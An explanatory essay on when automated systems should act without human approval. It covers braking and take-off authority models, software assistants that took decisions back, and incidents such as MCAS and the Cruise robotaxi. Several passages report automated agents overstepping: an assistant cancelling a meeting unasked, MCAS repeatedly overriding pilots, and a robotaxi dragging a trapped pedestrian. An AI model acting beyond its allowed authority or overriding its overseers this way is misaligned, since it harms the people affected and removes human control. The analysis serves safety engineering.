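Suppose that for each dangerous moment in which the driver does nothing, there are 100,000 safe moments in which she does nothing, and that the computer misclassifies one safe moment in 1,000 as dangerous, so P("U"|S) is 0.001. In those safe moments, it brakes needlessly 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 99 times. In the one dangerous moment, it brakes with probability 0.94. Needless interventions outnumber useful ones by about 105 to 1, even though the computer recognises 95% of dangers.

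That could still be worthwhile if accidents are costly enough. For each dangerous moment, automatic braking prevents 0.28 more accidents than warnings would, on average, but it also replaces 99 needless warnings with 99 needless brakings. It is the better choice only if

0.28 × cost of an accident > 99 × extra cost of needless braking over a needless warning

Automatic braking would therefore be worthwhile only if an accident did more than about 350 times that extra harm. If needless braking did harm only by occasionally causing a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, automatic braking would be worthwhile as long as fewer than one needless braking in 350 caused such a crash.

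The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. This table shows how large the harm from an accident must be, as a multiple of the extra harm from needless braking, before the machine should brake without waiting.

| Share of warnings that drivers act on in time | Computer finds false danger in 1 safe moment in 1,000 | In 1 safe moment in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,105 | 211 |
| 70% | 351 | 35 |
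| 10% | 117 | 12 |

The case for automatic braking is weak if drivers respond well to warnings, but much stronger if they have too little time to respond. Reducing false alarms strengthens the case further.

An automatic brake also has more time than a warning system to avoid false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can judge better if it waits for more information, but that a later warning leaves the driver less time. In the earlier example, a hazard appears 200 metres ahead of a car at 110 km/h, and braking has to begin within about 4.4 seconds on a dry road. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond, a warning must come within 2.9 seconds. A computer that brakes by itself can keep collecting information for the full 4.4 seconds. Comparing the two at the same false-alarm rate therefore somewhat underrates automatic braking.

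A designer can have the computer warn the driver first and brake only if she doesn't respond. This avoids overriding drivers who were about to act. But a driver who doesn't respond may have missed the warning, or she may have looked up and seen that nothing was wrong, and the computer can't easily distinguish the two cases.

### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

In the lane-change case, the computer has to prevent an action instead of supplying a missing one. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. Inferring what she intends is harder than detecting whether she is pressing the brake, so the computer is more likely to misjudge her.

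Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways of intervening. With hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while and she can't override it. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer, but she can still change lanes by turning it with more force. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, because it works whether or not the driver gives way. But if the computer is wrong about the traffic, hard protection stops her from making a safe and perhaps necessary lane change that soft protection would still allow.

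If the system stiffens the steering wheel because it has misjudged a driver's intentions, the mistake may do little harm, since a driver who isn't turning the wheel may not notice. A false warning would disturb her whether or not she was turning it.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they can't do or have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, and drivers would probably be less tolerant of one that sometimes blocked a safe manoeuvre.

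### An engine failure near take-off speed

In an airliner, who should have authority can change within a few seconds. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilots must either stop on the runway or take off and return to land. The standard rule is to stop if the failure comes before the aircraft reaches V1, the take-off decision speed, and to continue otherwise. The pilots calculate V1 for each flight from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

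The rule is simple but hard to apply because, according to Inagaki, the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. That time ends at V1. Code7700's *Abort Authority* quotes the certification rule, under which the stopping distance on a dry runway is calculated assuming that the pilot takes the first action to stop at V1. Suppose an aircraft is moving at 140 knots, is still accelerating at 1 metre per second squared on its remaining power, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. A two-second delay adds nearly 200 metres to the distance it needs to stop.

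An engine-failure alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Inagaki's model accounts for both, and for the chance that a pilot who can't tell whether the alert is true will hesitate. It compares the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer decides.

He concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

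A better display could reduce the need for the computer to decide. When an "engine failure" message appears, the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in Inagaki's experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with an improved display than when authority moved between person and computer.

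His result is a reason to switch authority by rule, since pilots near V1 have no time to discuss who should decide. It doesn't show how close to V1 the switch should happen on a real aircraft, which depends on how reliable the aircraft's sensors are and how bad the consequences of each kind of mistake are.

### Passing a decision back and forth

Many decisions allow more time than a take-off does, so a machine can ask a person first and take the decision back later. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied how the machine should decide when to take it back. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers.

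In an early version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then had assistants decide for themselves after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting nearly 50 times, five minutes at a time. A fixed time limit doesn't account for how bad a wrong decision would be or how much repeated delays inconvenience other people.

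Scerri and colleagues used what they call transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of moves. H(5)A, for example, means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for a move that gives the human more time, such as postponing a meeting. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the person, postpones the meeting if she hasn't answered, and makes the decision itself if she still doesn't answer. The extra time is most useful when she is moderately likely to reply, because someone very likely to reply soon doesn't need it and someone very unlikely to reply probably won't use it.

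The agent should take a decision back once

expected further cost of waiting > value of the person's decision − value of the agent's decision

Suppose the person's decision is worth 20 points more than the agent's, because she knows her own plans, and each minute of waiting loses 2 points. Users in the project took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, but an hour on a handheld device. If she is at her desk, waiting loses an expected 10 points, so the agent should ask her. If she has only the handheld device, waiting loses an expected 120 points, so the agent should decide.

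If the loss per minute and her chance of answering in the next minute stay the same, the agent should never take the decision back, however long it has already waited, because the expected further wait is still five minutes and the expected loss is still 10 points. But once her colleagues have arrived and the loss is 5 points per minute, the expected loss rises to 25 points, and the agent should make the decision itself.

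The group used the improved assistants for months, and its members report that the assistants consistently made sensible choices. Users still wanted to be sure they could make some decisions themselves, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid certain actions or require the agent to ask first.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using such strategies for today's software agents. An agent would also have to consider whether an action is reversible, what permissions it has and whether the person is available. The paper adds that a more autonomous agent should still respect the limits the user has set. For many of these agents, waiting does little harm. If a file can safely stay where it is until morning, an agent has little reason to delete it tonight without approval.

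### A general threshold

The braking, take-off and meeting examples all compare the harm from waiting for the person with the harm from acting without her. A machine should act without waiting when

d × (m − r) × C + W > (1 − d) × F + T

where

- d is the probability that intervention is needed, given everything the machine has observed
- m is the probability that the machine's action would then prevent the harm
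- r is the probability that the person would prevent it in time if the machine left the decision to her
- C is the cost of the harm
- W is the cost of waiting for her, apart from the harm itself
- F is the extra cost of intervening when there is no need
- T is the cost of the transfer, including any confusion it causes.

In the braking example, the alternative is a warning, so r is 0.7 and F is the extra cost of needless braking over a needless warning. Even after the computer has detected danger and an inactive driver, d is less than 1%, because false detections are far more common than real ones. If m is 1, as in the model, and W and T are left out, the inequality again gives a threshold of about 350.

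Different terms change in the other examples. As an aircraft approaches V1, r falls because the pilot has less time to understand what has happened. In the meeting, W rises once colleagues are waiting.

If the person is more likely than the machine to get it right in time, m − r is negative, and only the cost of waiting can justify acting without her. m may be high when the right response can be calculated from speed and distance. When the rules or purposes have changed in a way the machine can't detect, m may be low however fast it reacts, and its estimate of d may be wrong too. Designers measure error rates in situations they have thought to test, so the inequality is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations they keep a person in the system to handle.

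The cost of transfer stops control from changing hands for trivial gains. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Switching too often disrupted people's performance. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a similar rule mathematically. In its model, the person should hand over control when the machine's expected future cost is lower than hers by at least the cost of switching.

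However, their machine can take control only with the person's consent, so the model doesn't cover a driver who hasn't noticed the danger. It does allow for overrides that may fail. If an attempt works only half the time, the expected benefit of regaining control has to be at least twice the downside of attempting it.

### When the computer and the driver miss the same danger

A car's computer may miss the same hazards as the driver, because fog, glare and darkness can hide a hazard from both a camera and a person. A software monitor may likewise share the blind spots of the agent it watches. Inagaki and Sheridan do not account for this. They assume that the computer's checks on the traffic and on the driver fail independently, and they use a single detection rate for all dangers, whether or not the driver has noticed them.

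Suppose the computer detects 99% of dangers in good visibility and 59% in poor visibility. If a tenth of all dangers occur in poor visibility, it still detects 95% of dangers overall. But if half of the dangers that drivers fail to respond to occur in poor visibility, it detects only 79% of those. Automatic braking then prevents about 78% of the accidents instead of 94%.

Automatic braking is still better than a warning, which would prevent only about 55%, since a computer can't warn of a danger it hasn't detected. Shared blind spots are therefore a weak reason to prefer warnings, but a better reason not to count on automatic braking to compensate for an inattentive driver. Radar can help where it is too dark for a camera. Designers should also measure how often the system detects dangers that drivers have missed, because its average detection rate over all dangers can be misleading.

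### When the person has a reason the machine cannot see

A driver may steer towards an occupied lane because a child has run into the road. If the car's sensors haven't detected the child, the manoeuvre looks like a mistake, and hard protection would block it. The danger is greater when a machine blocks an action than when it takes one the person hasn't taken, because someone who acts deliberately is more likely to have a reason than someone who does nothing.

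Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the person take authority back from the machine, as with soft protection, including when automatic braking is mistaken. This gives up some safety, because a driver can also override the machine when she is wrong. It also helps only if she has time to override it.

An override also has to be something a person would do naturally under pressure. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway and pushed the controls to descend, but didn't follow the right procedure to cancel the climb. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and applied more force the other way, and he pushed harder. If the autopilot had given way when he pushed hard, he would not have needed to remember the procedure.

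A machine's intervention is more likely to be right when no sensible reason could explain what the person is doing. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full power to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had raised earlier to descend. Inagaki finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together, and argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Such a system would carry out the pilots' latest intention instead of overruling it.

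### Who takes the blame

If a machine determines when it takes control, people may be held responsible for events they couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame and so protects the technological system. The Observer gives the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and Uber's safety driver as examples.

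This is a serious objection to machine-initiated trading if the law continues to treat the person as fully responsible. Suppose a car brakes for a danger that doesn't exist and the vehicle behind hits it. The driver did not choose to brake and may have had no chance to prevent it, but she could still be held responsible because she is the person at the scene.

Keeping final authority with the human monitor doesn't solve the problem of situations that change faster than she can follow. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice. The monitor can end up as a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over, whether the machine acts too readily or waits for a decision she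 has no time to make.

A fairer arrangement would transfer responsibility along with authority. The machine would record when it took control, what it detected and whether the person could have overridden it. The manufacturer would answer for what happened while the machine was in control, and the person for what she could reasonably have done.

The rules would also have to cover cases where the machine should have acted and didn't. If a manufacturer had to pay whenever its car braked needlessly but could blame the driver whenever the car failed to brake, it would have a reason to make the car intervene too rarely. Uber accepted a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms.

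## Systems that already act when the person cannot, and how they fail

Fighter aircraft, ordinary cars and some small private aircraft already carry systems that take control without the operator's approval. These systems have saved lives when they only had to measure something and respond. Systems on the Boeing 737 MAX and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco also acted on their own, and people died or were seriously injured.

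### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or stare at a target for too long. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. To prevent them, the laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014.

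The system compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates an escape in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. As long as that escape would clear the ground by a set margin, the system does not intervene. When the margin is about to disappear, it flies the escape and then returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

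The height at which it must act depends on the dive. For an aircraft at speed v, diving at an angle θ and able to curve its path upwards with acceleration a, the height lost in the pull-up is

v²(1 − cos θ)/a

At 200 metres a second (about 390 knots), in a 60-degree dive and with a at 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 500 metres while pulling out. It loses another 173 metres if it first spends a second rolling upright, so the escape has to begin at about 670 metres, or 2,200 feet. At 300 metres a second, it has to begin at about 4,500 feet. Popular Science describes two activations in 2020, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, after the pilots had lost consciousness. In a 60-degree dive at 300 metres a second, an aircraft would hit the ground less than five seconds after passing 4,000 feet.

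The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to avoid impeding the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. A pilot attacking a ground target deliberately dives at it and pulls out late, so a system that acted even a second too soon would spoil the attack. After a few such nuisance activations, pilots would probably switch it off. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with one who is in control. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system rescued its first pilot from a steep strafing run, when it "kicked on at the very last possible second".

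The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Each count depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The two pilots in 2020 woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery, though the Air Force credits the system with saving them. The laboratory projects that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but these counts can't confirm that figure.

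### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to an object ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. Most systems warn the driver first and brake if she does not respond in time. She can usually override the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

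A car's automatic braking system cannot always wait as long as the fighter's system does before it acts. Suppose a driver can brake at 9 metres per second squared, or swerve two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared. To avoid a stationary vehicle at a speed of v metres per second, the driver must start braking v/18 seconds before impact or start swerving about 0.9 seconds before impact, whatever the speed. These times are equal at about 58 km/h. Below that speed, a system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve still has time to stop the car. At 100 km/h, a car that starts braking 0.9 seconds before impact will still hit the vehicle at about 65 km/h. On fast roads, the designer must either let the system brake while the driver might still be planning to steer, or accept that it will only make the crash less severe.

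The best evidence of what these systems achieve comes from research that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, carries out for a partnership of carmakers and the US government. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrians are smaller than cars and can step out at the last moment, and versions that detect them reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

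Automatic emergency braking systems still sometimes brake for nothing. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of sudden braking with no obstacle ahead. A steel plate over a trench can reflect radar much as a vehicle does, and a gap between two parked cars can look blocked until the approaching car is close. NHTSA's 2024 emergency-braking rule includes both situations as tests for false braking. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system ignore doubtful objects, but it then misses some real ones. Ford made that choice for stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

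### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland system can fly a small aircraft to a runway, land it and stop the engines. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, and announces its plans over the radio. A pilot can switch it off at any time.

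Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine King Air B200 flying over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft was built in 1984 and that Blackhawk Aerospace installed Autoland in February 2025. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen soon lose consciousness. Autoland took over and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

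AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* initially reported that the system had landed the plane after the pilot was incapacitated. But according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, both pilots were conscious, and after some confusion they decided to monitor the system instead of switching it off because flying conditions were difficult. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation*, reports that the operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment".

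Autoland detected a real loss of pressure but wrongly treated the pilots as unable to fly. The mistake did no harm because landing was a good outcome either way and the pilots could have intervened. One successful landing is little evidence of how reliable the system is.

### What the successes have in common

Each system has a narrow task. Auto GCAS determines whether the aircraft can still clear the ground, and emergency braking determines whether the car can still avoid what is ahead. Both can do this by measuring distances and speeds, and engineers can test the results against physics. Neither system needs information about where the person is going or why.

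Both systems also benefit from acting late. By the time Auto GCAS intervenes, nearly every pilot who could pull up and wanted to would have done it, so inaction is evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. The intervention then ends within seconds and the pilot or driver is back in charge, which leaves little time for the situation to change in a way the machine can't detect.

Autoland is an exception to this pattern because it flies for many minutes and keeps control of the aircraft unless someone takes it back. It can do this because its task ends at a known place, a runway, and air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away. A car that had to take an unconscious driver home would have no one to keep other traffic away.

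### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that used measurements to make a narrow decision. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which pushed the nose up in some manoeuvres. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to slower flight. An international panel of aviation authorities (JATR, 2019) described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

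MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the one it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read 21 degrees too high. The error dated from the sensor's overhaul, and testing had not caught it, according to a presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots countered it with the trim switch on the control column, it waited five seconds and pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

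Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. But Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the flight manuals or training. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew had the same fault and cut the power. They did not record this fully in the maintenance log, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists the omission among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' report.

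On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel, so they switched the motor back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure of this kind and three more to react. Boeing used these figures, but BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed-Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* reports that the international panel found no studies to support them. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". According to a US House committee's findings, reported by CBS News, six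 internal Boeing reports noted this over several years, but the company never told the FAA or its customers.

The difference between four seconds and ten is large because MCAS moved the stabiliser at a steady 0.27 degrees a second. A pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it after 1.1 degrees. A full push of 2.5 degrees took 9.3 seconds, so a pilot who needed ten would be too late to stop any of it. BNN Bloomberg reports that Boeing and the FAA had based their assessment of pilots' reactions on a slower rate of 0.20 degrees a second. At that rate, the stabiliser would move 0.8 degrees in four seconds.

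Boeing's four-second estimate of pilot reaction time helped place the failure in the "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. US certification rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about failures rated as major. The optimistic estimate therefore made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.

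The assumption also left out much of what the crews faced. The faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts about speed and altitude. Aerospace America reports that Boeing's 2016 simulator tests left out the stick shaker and other alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing also had not considered what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

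After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how to deal with the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. Its analysis projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if Boeing did not correct the problem. At a hearing, a committee chairman said the agency had also concluded that 99 in 100 crews could follow the instructions and react within 10 seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). The Ethiopian crash happened less than five months after the first.

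Boeing's fix brought MCAS closer to the systems that work. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree and only once per event, and the pilot can overcome it by pulling on the control column. Congress also passed a law, reproduced by govinfo, that requires manufacturers of such aircraft to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond.

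Comparing two sensors could have prevented both crashes, and MCAS would not have needed a deep understanding of the flight to do it. The pilots had the harder task of working out, in seconds, which of several alarms to believe. Those in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed, and those in Ethiopia had only recently learned of it.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi detected the first collision but slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before it struck her. One of its left wheels ran over her before it stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how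 GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The car then made her injuries worse. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), about 0.05 seconds after stopping, it began to pull out of the traffic lane with the woman still trapped beneath it. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet. It stopped only because its wheels were slipping, and its software did not detect from the slipping that her body was in the way. It came to rest with a wheel on her legs.

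According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. Pulling over is normally sensible because it clears the lane. In one collision, a car hit a pedestrian with its front and drove over her, but the software diagnosed a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

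Some of the evidence for the right answer was already in the car. Its sensors had registered the other driver hitting a pedestrian, and part of her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. She had dropped out of the view of the laser sensor that tracked objects, but a person who falls in front of a car just before a bump has probably not gone away. The Uber software in the Tempe crash had likewise failed to keep track of a pedestrian's history. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. (The human driver who hit her first fled.)

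The robotaxi requested remote help but started moving while remote staff were still connecting, according to Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. If its speed rose and fell evenly, the manoeuvre lasted about 3.5 seconds, too short for someone to open a video link and understand an unfamiliar scene. The car did not need to act so fast, because it had already stopped and another half minute in the lane would probably have disrupted other traffic very little.

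Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach after a failure. Koopman argues that the idea is inadequate for complicated situations, and this crash supports him, because driving to the kerb does not reduce risk when someone is under the car.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a company could drive for years without such a collision, so it would have had to anticipate the case. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's own statement, the state said it did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the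 dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

### Detecting a condition and judging a context

A machine detects a condition by checking whether a measurement has crossed a limit. Judging the context means working out which response is right given the rest of the situation. Detection can replace judgement as long as the same response is right nearly every time the limit is crossed. Each of these systems therefore depends on an assumption that it checks poorly or not at all.

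| System | Condition it detects | What its response takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The escape path is about to meet the ground | The pilot does not want to hit the ground |
| Emergency braking | The gap is closing too fast | The object is solid, and the driver is not about to steer round it |
| Autoland | Cabin pressure has fallen | The pilots can no longer fly |
| MCAS, before the fix | One sensor shows too steep an angle | The sensor is right |
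| Cruise's response to a collision | Something hit the side of the car | Nobody is under the car |

The assumption behind Auto GCAS is almost always true, because pilots have practically no reason to fly into a hillside. Emergency braking relies on an assumption that fails more often, so it sometimes brakes for a steel plate. The assumption behind Autoland failed in its first emergency, but landing was still safe. Cruise's assumption was usually true, but when it failed, the response caused the injury.

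The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Boeing could fix MCAS mainly by improving its detector and limiting the system's power. With better measurements of the force on its body, the Cruise car might have identified a frontal impact, but it would still have needed a rule for that case and another for a person who falls beside the car and rolls underneath. Engineers can keep adding such rules, but each covers only a situation that someone has thought of.

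### Whether learned models judge context better

Newer cars and robots increasingly rely on models that learn their behaviour from many examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Such a model might connect clues that no rule links, such as a pedestrian disappearing and a bump just afterwards.

Recent tests offer some evidence of progress. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 other places, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though its training had already covered jobs such as putting dishes in a sink. In October 2025 Nvidia reported that its driving model Alpamayo-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path, planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only the path. Such tests compare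 the planned path with one a human driver took, so a model can score well without having identified the driver's reasons for taking it.

Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers have over the same distance. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, although it comes from the company. It is much weaker evidence about rare events, because at the rate Cruise estimated for its own fault, cars would have between zero and six such collisions in that distance.

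A Waymo crash in Santa Monica illustrates that fast reactions do not guarantee good judgement. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near an elementary school. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one, with five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted faster than a person could, but that does not show that 17 mph was slow enough for the context, beside a line of cars at school drop-off time.

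A machine that misjudges unfamiliar situations could still request help if it could detect its own uncertainty. Engineers call a model well calibrated if the answers it rates as 90% certain are right 90% of the time. Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration in 2019, mostly with models that classify images. As they distorted the images, accuracy and calibration both got worse, so the models tended to be overconfident on the inputs where they made the most mistakes. Combining several separately trained models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

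Robotics researchers have since built methods for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. In a 2023 method by Ren and colleagues, a language model scores the actions a robot might take, and the robot asks if more than one scores above a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off using situations whose right answers they already know. This lets them guarantee a chosen success rate, but only while new situations resemble the old ones. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained a detector on the internal signals of robot models to predict when a task was about to fail. It worked on tasks that were not in its training data, but less accurately than on familiar ones.

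Learned models seem to be extending the range of situations that machines can handle, but their confidence estimates remain least reliable outside that range. Even a car that correctly detects its own uncertainty needs something safe to do. The Cruise car would have done less harm by staying where it was, but Waymo's cars blocked fire engines when they did so during the San Francisco blackout. The safer choice depends on who is nearby and what they need, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

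## Air defence and the judgement of who is a target

Air defence is the hardest case for human oversight. A crew may have less than a minute to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. If they wait too long, the people they protect may die, but they can't take back a shot at the wrong object. The right decision also depends on facts that radar doesn't measure, such as who is flying the aircraft, what they intend and whether the law allows an attack on them.

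### From detection to firing

An engagement has five steps. Radar detects an object and starts to track it. A computer uses the object's speed, height and path to classify it as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew or the computer then works out whose it is, partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A person or the computer authorises the attack under the rules of engagement, and a launcher fires.

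An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it is hostile. The aircraft may be friendly with a failed transponder, or it may be a civilian aircraft that can't answer a military code.

The operator's part in these steps depends on the mode.

| Mode | What the computer does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
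| Manual | Displays the radar picture | Classifies, identifies, decides and fires | Nothing is launched |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks, classifies and supports the decision | Authorises each engagement | Nothing is launched |
| Automatic | Carries out the whole sequence | Can halt an engagement | The system fires |

The American Patriot system has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how they work and what went wrong with them. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. If the crew hesitates, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode but can fire in automatic mode, where the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

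The time available before launch depends on how far away the radar detects the missile and how fast everything moves. If a defender detects a missile at distance D and must hit it no closer than d, the time is

(D − d)/v − d/u

where v is the missile's speed and u the interceptor's average speed. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, because the Earth's curve hides it. Suppose the ship has to hit it at least 5 km away with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. A missile flying at 270 metres a second leaves about 80 seconds for every step before launch. One flying at 900 metres a second leaves about 20, and less if the ship wants time for a second shot.

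### A mode built for a different war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

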